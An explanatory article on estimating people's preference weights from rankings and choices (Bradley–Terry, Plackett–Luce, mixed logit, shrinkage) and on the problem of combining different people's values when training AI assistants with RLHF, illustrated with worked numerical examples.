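# Estimating individual preference weights from rankings, and combining different people's values for an AI system

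## Preferences, features and weights

Preference estimation means estimating how much each person cares about the properties of a set of options from how they rank or choose between them. Someone who keeps ranking the cheaper flat above the larger one probably gives price more weight than floor space, and an analyst with enough such rankings can roughly estimate both weights. Transport planners use these methods to forecast how commuters will travel, and market researchers use them to design products. AI developers now use a version of them to train assistants on human judgements of the assistants' replies.

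That last use raises a further problem, because one assistant serves many people who do not all want the same thing from it. Working out what each person values is an empirical task, but even knowing everyone's values exactly would not settle what a single system should do when those values differ.

### Features, weights and utility

An *alternative* is any one of the options being compared, such as a flat, a bus route or a reply from an AI assistant. A *feature* is a measurable property of an alternative, such as how detailed a reply is or how warm its tone is. Analysts usually treat an alternative as just a list of its features. *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (Batley, 2007) takes this convention from the economist Lancaster's 1966 work.

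A person's *preference weights* are numbers, one for each feature, that record how much that person likes or dislikes it. A positive weight means liking, a negative weight means dislike, and zero means indifference. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results, and the total is the alternative's *utility* for that person:

utility = (weight on detail × detail) + (weight on warmth × warmth) + …

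In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for chatbot replies. They gave the language model GPT-4o a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible replies, and had it propose features on which the replies differed. A smaller language model then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of 20 features. For humour, 1 meant a completely serious reply and 5 a highly playful one. Each user picked a favourite reply to every question, and the fitting procedure looked for the 20 weights that made those picks most likely. GPT-4o also simulated the users, who were characters such as a person who likes short, expert-level, impersonal answers. The study therefore shows that the procedure can be carried out, but it is much weaker evidence that 20 numbers can describe a real person's taste in replies.

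Nobody has to name the features in advance. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find features from many raters' comparisons, then described each rater by a set of weights on those features. People don't need to be able to explain their own tastes for this to work, but a weight may apply to a property with no obvious name.

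*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives the usual reasons for modelling preferences as a weighted sum: sums are easy to compute with and interpret, and the complications of people's tastes can go into the features. For example, no single weight on detail can describe a reader who wants some detail but not too much. If the square of detail is added as a second feature, however, weights of 2 on detail and −2 on its square give a utility that peaks at a detail of 0.5 and falls on either side. The list of features limits the model more than the sum does, because a property missing from the list cannot have its own weight.

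### Three people and three replies

Suppose an assistant can answer a question in three ways. Reply A is detailed but cold, reply B is warm but lacks detail, and reply C is fairly detailed and fairly warm. If we score each reply from 0 to 1, first on detail and then on warmth, we get A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.7).

Three people will read the answer. Ana has weights (1, 0), which means she wants detail and is indifferent to warmth. Ben has weights (0.9, 0.3), so one unit of detail is worth three units of warmth to him. Chloe has weights (0, 6) and cares only about warmth. Ben's utility for C, for example, is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84.

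| Person | Weights (detail, warmth) | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | A, C, B |
| Ben | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | A, C, B |
| Chloe | (0, 6) | 0 | 6 | 4.2 | B, C, A |

Ana and Ben rank the replies A, C, B. Chloe ranks them B, C, A, which is the exact reverse.

*Ordinal* information gives only the order of the alternatives. *Cardinal* information also gives the size of the differences between them. Ana and Ben rank the replies in the same order, but the table shows that the differences vary in size. For Ana, C is 0.3 worse than A, which is three tenths of the distance between her best reply and her worst. For Ben, C is only 0.06 worse than A, which is a tenth of the distance between his best and worst.

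If a person always chooses consistently, the standard economic theory of choice needs only the order of their preferences. As Batley sets out, numbers can represent a person's preferences among finitely many alternatives if the person can compare any two of them and, whenever they prefer x to y and y to z, also prefers x to z. Any other numbers in the same order represent the preferences equally well. Ana's utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 could just as well be 1, 0.49 and 0, or 1,000, 2 and 1.

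Even full cardinal information about each person separately doesn't tell us how one person's gains compare with another's. Chloe's best reply has a utility of 6 and Ana's has a utility of 1, but this doesn't mean that Chloe gains six times as much from getting her way. That would be an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss, and it needs a separate justification.

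### Choices with noise in them

Real people are less consistent than the table implies. The psychologist Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that the same person gives different answers when comparing the same two things on different occasions, such as when judging which of two handwriting specimens is better. He proposed that each specimen makes an impression that varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment.

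A judge who compares two specimens repeatedly will often reverse the verdict if they are nearly equal in quality and almost never if they are far apart, so the frequency of reversals measures the distance between them. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, a judge who picks one specimen over another in 76 percent of trials places them about one unit apart, where the unit is the standard deviation of a single impression.

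Economists later gave the name *random utility model* to the general idea. On each occasion a person's utility for every alternative receives a random addition, and the person chooses the alternative with the highest total. What the model predicts depends on the distribution of those additions. Thurstone used the normal curve. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the version most common in AI, in which the additions are independent and follow a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. The chance of preferring x to y is then

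P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of x − utility of y)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, and the function on the right is the logistic function. When two options have equal utility, the chance of picking either is one half. As the gap grows, the chance of picking the option with higher utility approaches 1. Ana, with a gap of 0.3, picks A over C about 57 percent of the time. Ben, with a gap of 0.06, picks A over C about 51.5 percent of the time. A long run of repeated choices could therefore reveal a difference between them that one ranking could not. Chloe would pick A over B roughly once in 400 tries.

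In 1959 the mathematician and psychologist Luce derived the same formula from a condition on the choice probabilities, without modeling the mental process behind them. According to a summary by Decision Science News, the condition implies that each alternative has a positive strength, and that the chance of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths on offer. If the strength is e raised to the utility, Luce's rule for two alternatives is the Bradley–Terry model. When Ana chooses among all three replies, the rule gives chances of about 47 percent for A, 35 percent for C and 17 percent for B. Applying the rule again to the alternatives left after each pick gives the probability of a whole ranking.

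Normal and Gumbel noise give almost identical predictions for choices between pairs. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that Luce's own book included a table showing this. Yellott also showed that once people choose among three alternatives as well, Gumbel noise is the only kind that makes Thurstone's model equivalent to Luce's.

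The noise makes utility cardinal, because the size of the gaps between utilities now affects what the model predicts. Squaring Ana's utilities, for example, keeps her order the same but widens the gap between A and C from 0.3 to 0.51, which raises the predicted chance of her picking A from 57 to 62 percent. This cardinal information comes partly from the choices and partly from the assumption about noise. Batley considers cardinal utility a legitimate working device as long as nobody infers more from the numbers than the order supports, but finds that some common economic measures of people's gains and losses depend on such inferences.

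Even then, two things remain undetermined. Adding the same constant to all of a person's utilities changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same positive number. For example, Chloe would make exactly the same choices with weights of (0, 6) as with weights of (0, 1) and one sixth of the noise. The overall size of a person's weights, called their *scale*, therefore reflects both how much the person cares and how consistently they answer.

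### From commuters to chatbots

Thurstone and Luce were mainly interested in how individuals judge, while the economist Daniel McFadden wanted to forecast what populations would do. In a 1974 paper, he tied the logistic formula to measurable features of the alternatives, such as the time and cost of a journey. He also interpreted the noise differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts the psychologists' view that choice is inherently random with McFadden's view that each person chooses deterministically and the randomness represents what the analyst does not know. On McFadden's reading, the noise can include differences in taste between people. This is harmless enough when forecasting train passengers, but less obviously so when the aim is to respect what each person wants.

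McFadden tested his model on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. He writes in Access Magazine that the official forecast gave BART about 15 percent of work trips, while his team's model, based on a survey of individual travellers, gave it 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use buses once the trains ran. An accurate total is therefore not enough to show that a model's fitted weights reflect a person's values, since some parts of the model can still be wrong.

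AI developers adopted these models because they had no better way to tell a system what a good reply is, and nobody can write down a formula for it. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that people can't put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text, but they can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. The Bradley–Terry model was built for this kind of comparison.

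The standard procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good example replies. They have it produce pairs of replies to many prompts, and people called *annotators* mark the better reply in each pair. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment, and the annotator prefers a reply that gives a polite apology with a new deadline over one that advises the student to say they were busy. The developers then fit a *reward model*, a function that scores a reply to a given prompt, by adjusting it until the Bradley–Terry formula makes the annotators' choices as likely as possible. The reward model is usually a large neural network, with no hand-written list of features. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce replies that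 score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text.

### One reply for three people

An ordinary reward model gives each reply to a prompt a single score, so it ranks A, B and C in the same order for every reader. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49 percent unhappy every time, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

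Thurstone had already seen a version of this problem. He thought it was safe to pool a group's judgements on one scale as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Ana, Ben and Chloe are split in this way over the elements that distinguish the replies.

Estimating one person's weights is a separate task from combining different people's values. More answers from Ana would improve the estimate of her weights, and her new choices could show that the estimate is wrong. But even unlimited answers from Ana, Ben and Chloe can't establish how much Chloe's wishes should count relative to the other two's. Developers who fit one reward model to everyone's answers don't avoid that question because, as Rawat notes, fitting the model applies some rule for combining people, whether or not anyone chose it.

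Suppose the estimates in the table are exactly right, and the assistant must send all three people the same reply. A is the favourite of two of them. B is the favourite of the third, whose numbers are by far the largest, if numbers can be compared between people. C is nobody's favourite and nobody's last choice. Voting rules and sums of utility can pick different winners from this table, so accurate estimates alone don't settle which reply the assistant should give.

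## Estimating one person's weights from a ranking

The table of utilities shows how Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings follow from their weights. In practice, an analyst sees the rankings and has to infer the weights. The standard method is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. This requires a formula for the probability of any ranking.

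### The probability of a ranking

The formula builds on Luce's choice rule, in which an alternative's strength is e raised to its utility and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total strength on offer. The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of such choices. Ana picks her favourite of the three replies, then the better of the two that remain, and the last reply takes last place by default. Writing u(A) for the utility of A, the probability of her ranking is the product of the two choice probabilities:

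P(A, C, B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^u(C)) × e^u(C) / (e^u(B) + e^u(C)).

Ana's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.7, so the strengths are 2.72, 1 and 2.01. She picks A first with probability 2.72/5.73, or 0.47, and then picks C over B with probability 2.01/3.01, or 0.67. Her ranking therefore has probability of about 0.32. Ben's has probability 0.25, because his utilities are closer together. Chloe's ranking of B, C, A has probability 0.856 × 0.985, or about 0.84.

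So under the model, Ana would give the order that matches her utilities only about a third of the time. She would give the reverse of that order about 7 percent of the time, and C, A, B about 26 percent of the time.

Multiplying the choice probabilities in this way doesn't require people to build rankings from the top down. Suppose Ana forms one noisy impression of each reply and sorts the replies by those impressions. If the noise is Gumbel, her rankings have exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities, as *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) sets out.

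Economists and marketing researchers reached the same model separately. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* credits the economists' version, the *rank-ordered logit*, to a 1981 paper by Beggs, Cardell and Hausman, and says marketing researchers called theirs the *exploded logit*. The manual for the statistics program Stata lists both names, along with Plackett–Luce, for a single command. To forecast demand for electric cars, Beggs and colleagues asked people to rank descriptions of hypothetical vehicles. According to *Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, they chose households with several cars and driving habits likely to suit an electric one. Even so, they found a low market share, and the main worry was range.

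### Finding the weights

To estimate weights, replace each utility with the weighted sum of the reply's features. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. If d is the weight on detail and h the weight on warmth, the log-likelihood of Ana's ranking is

[d − log(e^d + e^h + e^(0.7d + 0.7h))] + [0.7d + 0.7h − log(e^h + e^(0.7d + 0.7h))].

The first bracket represents her choice of A from all three replies, and the second represents her choice of C over B. Each additional ranking adds more brackets of the same kind.

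This function is concave, meaning that it never curves upward, so a search can't get stuck on a false peak. Each choice contributes a slope equal to the features of the chosen reply minus the average features of the replies still on offer, where the average uses the model's current choice probabilities. The curvature is minus the variance of those features under the same probabilities. Since a variance can't be negative, the curvature can't be positive.

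Suppose the search starts from weights of (0, 0), at which all six rankings are equally likely. In the first choice, A has more detail than the average of all three (1 against 0.57) and less warmth (0 against 0.57). In the second choice, C has more detail than the average of C and B (0.7 against 0.35) and less warmth (0.7 against 0.85). These differences add up to a slope of +0.78 for detail and −0.72 for warmth, so the search raises the weight on detail and lowers the one on warmth. The Newton–Raphson method uses the curvature to calculate how far to move, then repeats the calculation at the new point. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to fit the weights in a Plackett–Luce model of tennis and horse racing.

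Concavity depends on the utility being a weighted sum. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, meet this condition for language models by assuming that only the last layer of the reward model changes during training, so the rest of the network acts as a fixed list of features. Developers usually train the whole network, and concavity is then no longer guaranteed.

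With a single ranking, no finite weights fit best, because larger weights always fit better. Weights of (1, 0) give Ana's ranking a probability of 0.32, (10, 0) 0.95 and (20, 0) 0.998. Dong and colleagues prove that a single finite best estimate exists only if every set of non-zero weights conflicts with at least one observed choice, so the person has to be somewhat inconsistent. One ranking doesn't determine the direction of the weights either. Someone with weights of (−1, −3), who mildly dislikes detail and strongly dislikes warmth, would also rank the replies A, C, B.

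Repeated answers solve both problems, though slowly. Suppose Ana ranks the same three replies 100 times. She will probably give the reverse order a few times, and once the data include both orders, a finite best estimate exists. A large-sample calculation gives standard errors of about 0.43 for her weight on detail, whose true value is 1, and 0.41 for her weight on warmth. The difference between the two weights has a standard error of only 0.20, because in these replies more detail usually comes with less warmth.

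Few people will rank anything 100 times, so analysts usually add something to keep the estimates finite. In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) use models that give each item its own strength, and add made-up comparisons with a hypothetical item. These comparisons also pull the estimated strengths towards equality. Others penalise large weights directly, but with little data, the size of the fitted weights depends heavily on how strong a penalty the analyst chose.

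### A ranking and its pairs

If Ana said only that she preferred A to B, the analyst would learn that she probably gives detail more weight than warmth. Weights of (0.9, 0.6) fit that answer, but they give C the highest utility, 1.05, so her full ranking is evidence against them.

Many analysts split a ranking into pairs so that they can use Bradley–Terry software. Ana's ranking becomes A over C, A over B and C over B. If these were three independent answers, their joint probability would be 0.57 × 0.73 × 0.67, or 0.28, but the ranking's probability under the model is 0.32. The answers aren't independent, because anyone who ranks A above C and C above B has already ranked A above B. Treating them as independent also assigns about 21 percent of the probability to circular answers, such as A over C, C over B and B over A, which no ranking can contain.

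Under the Plackett–Luce model, pairs from one ranking are independent if no item appears in more than one of them, so *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits rankings into such pairs for its statistical tests. But splitting a ranking of three replies this way leaves only one pair and discards the rest of the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues studied the effect of splitting rankings into all possible pairs because OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, did this with its annotators' rankings. They prove that splitting rankings this way still leads to the right weights given enough data, but that fitting the whole ranking gives more precise estimates in large samples. For Ana's 100 rankings, splitting raises the standard error of her weight on detail only from 0.43 to 0.44. But an analyst who treats the data as 300 independent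 comparisons would report 0.38 and be noticeably overconfident. The double counting grows with the length of the ranking, since ten replies give 45 pairs but only nine successive choices.

Neither approach consistently does better in practice. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the AI model GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how much progress the arm had made on a task. They trained some reward models on the whole rankings and others on the same rankings split into pairs. In two of the three tasks, one of these two approaches had the highest average success rate among the preference-based methods. They also cite earlier work in which splitting did better in experiments, even though theory favours whole rankings. Because an AI model supplied all the rankings, the study can't show how human fatigue affects either approach.

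### What rankings can't reveal

However many rankings Ana gives, they can't show whether she likes all the replies or hates all of them, because adding a constant to all her utilities doesn't change any prediction.

For the same reason, we can't estimate the weight of a feature that never varies. If A, B and C are all equally polite, politeness adds the same amount to each score, and Ana's ranking would be the same whether or not she cared about it. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two options that score (1, 1) and (1, 0) on two features. Comparing them gives information only about the second weight.

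Features that always change together cause a subtler problem. Suppose Ana only compares A with B. Warmth rises by one whenever detail falls by one, so her answers depend only on the difference between her two weights. Weights of (1, 0) and (5, 4) would predict the same answers. They predict different choices once C is available, because someone with weights of (5, 4) would put C first. A model fitted only to A and B could predict those choices perfectly and still recommend the wrong reply.

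In general, the data must contain at least as many independent feature differences as there are weights. Three replies supply two such differences, just enough to estimate the weights for detail and warmth. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues used 20 chatbot features, so a single ranking would have to cover at least 21 replies. Most studies use many questions instead. The requirement is looser if most of a person's weights are zero. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, give an exact condition for this case, which depends on the *Kruskal rank* of the feature data. This is the largest number k such that, in any group of k features, none is a combination of the others.

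Analysts sometimes also give each reply a strength of its own, to cover whatever the listed features miss. Dong and colleagues prove that adding fixed features to such a model doesn't improve its fit, because each reply's strength can absorb their whole contribution. Their model relies on features that change from one contest to the next, such as a tennis player's age.

### Strong feelings or steady answers

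Choices also don't reveal the scale of a person's weights, because they depend only on how large the weights are relative to the noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of Gumbel noise as π²/(6μ²), where μ is the scale parameter. The standard deviation is about 1.28 when μ is 1, as in all the calculations above, and about 0.21 when μ is 6.

| Chloe's weights | Standard deviation of her noise | Chance of ranking B, C, A |
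|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 1.28 | 84% |
| (0, 1) | 0.21 | 84% |
| (0, 1) | 1.28 | 32% |

The top two rows describe people we couldn't tell apart with any set of questions. One cares intensely about warmth and answers with ordinary consistency. The other cares about warmth only as much as Ana cares about detail, but answers very consistently. Chloe's 6 could describe either of them, which matters when we add her utilities to Ana's.

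In *Multinomial logit*, the Transport and Mobility Laboratory warns students that the scale exists even though it cannot be identified. As the noise grows, choices approach an even split between the options, and as it shrinks, the person gets closer to always picking the best one. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025) concludes that fitted weights from different studies are not comparable, because each study has its own scale.

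Rescaling multiplies all of a person's weights by the same number, so the ratios between them stay the same. However noisy Ben's answers are, one unit of detail is worth three units of warmth to him. Changes in one person's weights can also be informative. If all of Ben's fitted weights halved when he answered in a hurry, the natural explanation would be that his noise had doubled. But this assumes that his tastes stayed the same, which we can't confirm from the rankings alone.

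### When a new option changes the odds

Luce's rule implies that the odds of choosing one alternative over another don't depend on which other alternatives are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In an example from Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, a traveller is twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a bus is introduced and takes a quarter of the trips, then under the model half the trips must be by car and a quarter on foot, which keeps the odds of driving over walking at two to one.

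That may be reasonable for one bus, but it fails when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the operator adds a red bus that differs only in colour. *Discussion of modeling assumptions* calls this perhaps the most famous case in which the assumption is too strong. The model predicts that adding the red bus cuts driving from half of trips to a third, with each bus also taking a third. More plausibly, the commuter drives as often as before and splits the bus trips between the two colours.

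An assistant that writes several replies to the same question can easily produce two that are nearly identical, like the red and blue buses. Suppose it also offers Ana a paraphrase of A with the same features. Under the model, her chance of choosing C falls from 35 to 24 percent. But if she sees the two versions of A as one option, she will still choose C 35 percent of the time, B 17 percent and each version of A about 24 percent.

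An analyst who fits the model to those first choices will conclude that Ana prefers C to A. The fitted weights are about (1.5, 1.2), while her actual weights are (1, 0). The fitted weights reproduce her choices among the four replies exactly, so the analyst can't tell from the fit that Ana doesn't value warmth. The analyst could catch the error by asking Ana to choose between A and C alone, where she would still pick A about 57 percent of the time. Removing near-copies before asking her to choose would prevent the error.

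### Careless lower ranks

The Plackett–Luce model assumes people choose their second and third places as carefully as their first. If the noise in Ana's choices doubled after her first pick, her chance of putting C above B would fall from 67 to 59 percent. An analyst who assumed constant noise would underestimate how much the difference between C and B matters to her.

Researchers have often found that weights fitted to lower ranks are smaller than those fitted to first choices. The usual explanations are that ranking many things is tiring, or that people are less sure about options they like less. The second is associated with Hausman and Ruud's *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (1987). To limit these problems, some researchers restrict how much they ask people to rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven options at a time.

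However, the pattern doesn't prove that people were careless. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, explain that a misspecified model can also produce it. A ranking can be split into successive logit choices only if the noise is Gumbel. If the noise has a different distribution, the weights fitted to different ranks can differ even when the person is equally careful throughout.

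Fitting the first choices and the later choices separately helps distinguish extra noise from other problems. If the later weights are all smaller by the same factor, extra noise could explain it, and the ratios between weights are still usable. If the ratios change, the model is wrong in some other way, or the person is using a different standard for the lower places. Hausman and Ruud also developed an estimator that recovers the ratios even when the noise doesn't have the shape the model assumes, but it only works for features that vary continuously.

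### Which comparisons enter the data

Surveys, shops and AI developers decide which options a person gets to compare, and those decisions can distort the estimates. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) try to correct for this using a Taiwanese online wine shop's records of 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers. They group the wines by region, grape and price, and treat a customer who bought from one group and never from another as preferring the first. They then fit a logistic model to these pairs, sharing information between customers with similar purchases.

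Customers can't buy a wine they never noticed, so Chen and colleagues give more weight to comparisons that rarely appear in the data. They estimate the chance that each group of wines is available for comparison, multiply the two chances for each pair, and weight the pair by the inverse of the product. If two groups each have a 20 percent chance, for example, the pair has a 4 percent chance and gets a weight of 25.

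The correction depends on measuring those chances accurately, which is hard with the wine data. The method counts a pair as observable when the data contain a comparison between the two items, which here means that the customer bought one and not the other. This leaves out pairs where the customer saw and bought both, and it includes pairs where the customer bought one and never saw the other, as if they had rejected it. The estimated chances therefore mix what customers saw with what they liked, although the weighting is meant to separate the two.

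The full model predicts purchases better than popularity alone. When each recommends one new group of wines per customer, 4.1 percent of the model's suggestions match a later purchase, compared with 3.0 percent for the most popular group. But the study doesn't test the model without the weighting, so the improvement may come entirely from the rest of the model. The pairs also overlap heavily. Someone who bought from 3 groups out of 100 would generate 291 comparisons, but three purchases provide far less evidence than 291 independent comparisons would.

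AI developers often select comparisons on purpose, commonly by sampling several replies, having a judge pick the best and pairing it with another reply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data if the judge never makes a mistake (*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, 2026). When the losing reply is drawn independently of the winner, the fitted scores keep the judge's order, but the gaps between them depend on how the developers sampled the replies.

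Suppose A, B and C are equally likely to appear, and the winner is the better of two draws. The formula then gives Ana and Ben the same fitted gaps, 0.51 between A and C and 1.10 between C and B. The true gaps are 0.3 and 0.7 for Ana, and 0.06 and 0.54 for Ben. If the winner is instead the best of four draws, the fitted gaps grow to 1.47 and 2.71, although nobody's tastes have changed. Data like these can therefore show what a person prefers, but not how strongly.

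Choosing questions carefully can also save effort. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose difference in features the earlier answers cover least well. If Ana had compared only A with B, the next question would include C. Choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't invalidate the likelihood, because the formula gives the probability of each answer given the question. The wine data are different because the customer's purchases determine whether a comparison exists.

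Collecting more comparisons does not always make up for poor coverage. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which picking the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the analyst collects. An option that rarely appears can get a high score by luck. They propose ranking options by a cautious lower estimate of their scores, which penalizes options with little evidence.

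*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) combines active selection with a weighted sum of features. To choose rules for a pandemic lockdown, for example, the method generates hypothetical outcomes with different numbers of critical cases and levels of restriction. It then selects for comparison the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that remain plausible. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, which the researchers suspect makes them easier to judge. They tested the method with simulated preferences and an AI model's answers, so the tests don't show whether people find such pairs easier.

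## Estimating many people's weights from a few answers each

Even if Ana ranked the three replies 100 times, the estimate of her weight on detail would have a standard error of 0.43, and few users will answer close to 100 questions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes two datasets used to train reward models for individual users. PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, has 1,287 users after filtering, with about six conversations each. The other dataset, in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, has about 3,750 comparisons per annotator but only 40 annotators.

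Six conversations are too few to estimate a person's weights from their answers alone. Analysts therefore estimate many people's weights together, so that each person's estimate can also draw on everyone else's answers.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

Suppose people's weights on detail follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A new user's own answers suggest a weight of 3, but the user has given only a few, so the error in that estimate also has a variance of 1. The best guess combines the two sources and gives more influence to the one with the smaller variance:

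estimate = (own estimate / error variance + population mean / population variance) / (1 / error variance + 1 / population variance).

Both variances are 1 here, so the estimate is 2, halfway between 3 and 1. If the user had given fewer answers and the error variance were 4, the estimate would be (3/4 + 1) / (1/4 + 1), or 1.4. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*, and it weakens as a person gives more answers.

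The analyst can estimate the population's mean and variance from people's answers. For example, if people's separate estimates have a variance of 5, and estimation error accounts for 4 of it, real differences between people account for the other 1. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* treats each person's weights as a draw from a population distribution, and calculates together which weights and which distribution are plausible given everyone's answers.

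When the error variance is 4, shrinkage cuts the average squared error across the population from 4 to 0.8. But it can make estimates worse for people with unusual values. Someone whose true weight is 5 would get an estimate of 1.8 on average, and their expected squared error would rise from 4 to 10.4. In this example, shrinkage increases the expected squared error for anyone whose true weight is more than about 2.45 from the mean, which is roughly 1.4 percent of people. Their estimates also tend to be too close to the mean.

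Shrinkage can change which reply a person gets. Suppose the weights on detail and warmth both have a population mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and Chloe's own answers happen to give exactly her true weights, (0, 6). With an error variance of 4 for each weight, shrinkage turns them into (0.8, 2). Her true utilities are 6 for B and 4.2 for C, but the estimates are 2 and 1.96, so B is barely ahead. With an error variance of 5, C would come first, and the assistant would send Chloe a reply she likes much less than B.

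Shrunken estimates also make people look more alike than they are. If the true weights have a variance of 1 across the population and the error variance is 4, the estimates have a variance of only 0.2. An analyst who wants to know how much people disagree should use the fitted population distribution rather than the individual estimates.

The scale problem also applies here. The model may treat someone who answers very consistently as someone with unusual values, and shrink their weights toward the group average.

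Shrinkage is still used. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a study of preferences between AI-generated images, represents each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation, and penalises large deviations. A penalty proportional to the square of the deviation is equivalent to assuming that people's weights are normally distributed around the shared part.

### Mixed logit

Economists use the same idea in a model called *mixed logit*, in which each person chooses according to the logistic formula, with weights that vary across the population. The analyst calculates the probability of a person's answers by averaging over all the weights that person might have.

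That average usually has no exact formula, so a computer approximates it by drawing many sets of weights from the assumed distribution, calculating the probability of the person's whole series of answers under each set, and taking the mean. The fitting procedure then adjusts the distribution until the observed answers are as likely as possible. To estimate one person's weights, the analyst averages the same draws, counting each in proportion to how probable that person's answers are under it.

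Mixed logit also relaxes the independence of irrelevant alternatives for the population as a whole. Suppose half the users have Ana's weights and half have Chloe's. If all three replies are available, about as many people choose A (24 percent) as C (25 percent). If B is removed, 29 percent choose A and 71 percent choose C, because most people who chose B want warmth and move to C. A single set of weights for everyone would keep the odds between A and C the same.

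The analyst has to choose the shape of the distribution. The normal distribution is the most common choice, but it allows weights of either sign. For a feature such as price, which nobody wants more of, analysts often use a distribution that stays on one side of zero. The choice matters most for people who gave few answers, since their estimates then depend mostly on the distribution. A single bell curve also fits badly if people fall into two camps, because it peaks between them, where there may be nobody.

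### The Moral Machine

An early attempt to estimate moral values in this way used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people. Visitors typically judged 13 scenarios, choosing in each whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The scenarios used twenty kinds of character, who differed in age, gender, fitness, social status and species. They could be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians could be crossing on a green or a red light.

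*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) converts each outcome into counts of 18 features, such as how many of the characters are old, female or doctors. An outcome's utility is the weighted sum of these counts, and the logistic function gives the probability of swerving. Each respondent's 18 weights come from a normal distribution for their group, which can be a country or a culture.

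The model also estimated how weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too. If the data show this pattern, a respondent's answer about an infant also shifts the estimate of how much they care about saving a pregnant woman, even if no pregnant woman has appeared in their scenarios.

The researchers tested the hierarchical model by fitting it to the first eight answers from each of 4 to 128 respondents, then predicting each person's other five. They compared it with a model that gave everyone the same weights and one that estimated each person's weights separately. Adding respondents didn't improve the separate estimates, because each used only one person's answers. The hierarchical model kept improving as the sample grew, and it predicted better than either alternative.

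However, eight either-or answers can't determine 18 weights, so much of each person's fitted profile comes from the group. If most people answer the next five questions the same way, the model could predict a person's answers well and still be wrong about how that person differs from the rest.

In 22,451 judgements from 1,727 respondents in the United States, people took longer over scenarios in which the model gave the two choices similar probabilities. The researchers hadn't used response times to fit the weights, so this is some separate evidence that the model's utility gaps reflect how hard people found the decisions. They didn't combine the respondents' weights into a single rule for cars, a step that other researchers took using a voting method.

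### Dividing people into groups

A *mixture model* assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own weights. A person's answers indicate which group they probably belong to, and that group's weights are used as the estimate of theirs.

Suppose 90 percent of users have Ana's weights and 10 percent have Chloe's. A new user prefers B to A. Someone like Ana gives that answer 27 percent of the time, and someone like Chloe almost always does. The chance that the new user is like Chloe rises from 10 to 29 percent, so the user is still more likely to be like Ana. A second such answer, to a different question with the same trade-off, raises the chance to 60 percent, and a third raises it to 85 percent. If the new user had preferred A, they would almost certainly be like Ana, and one answer would be enough to tell. People in small groups therefore have to answer more questions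 before the model places them correctly.

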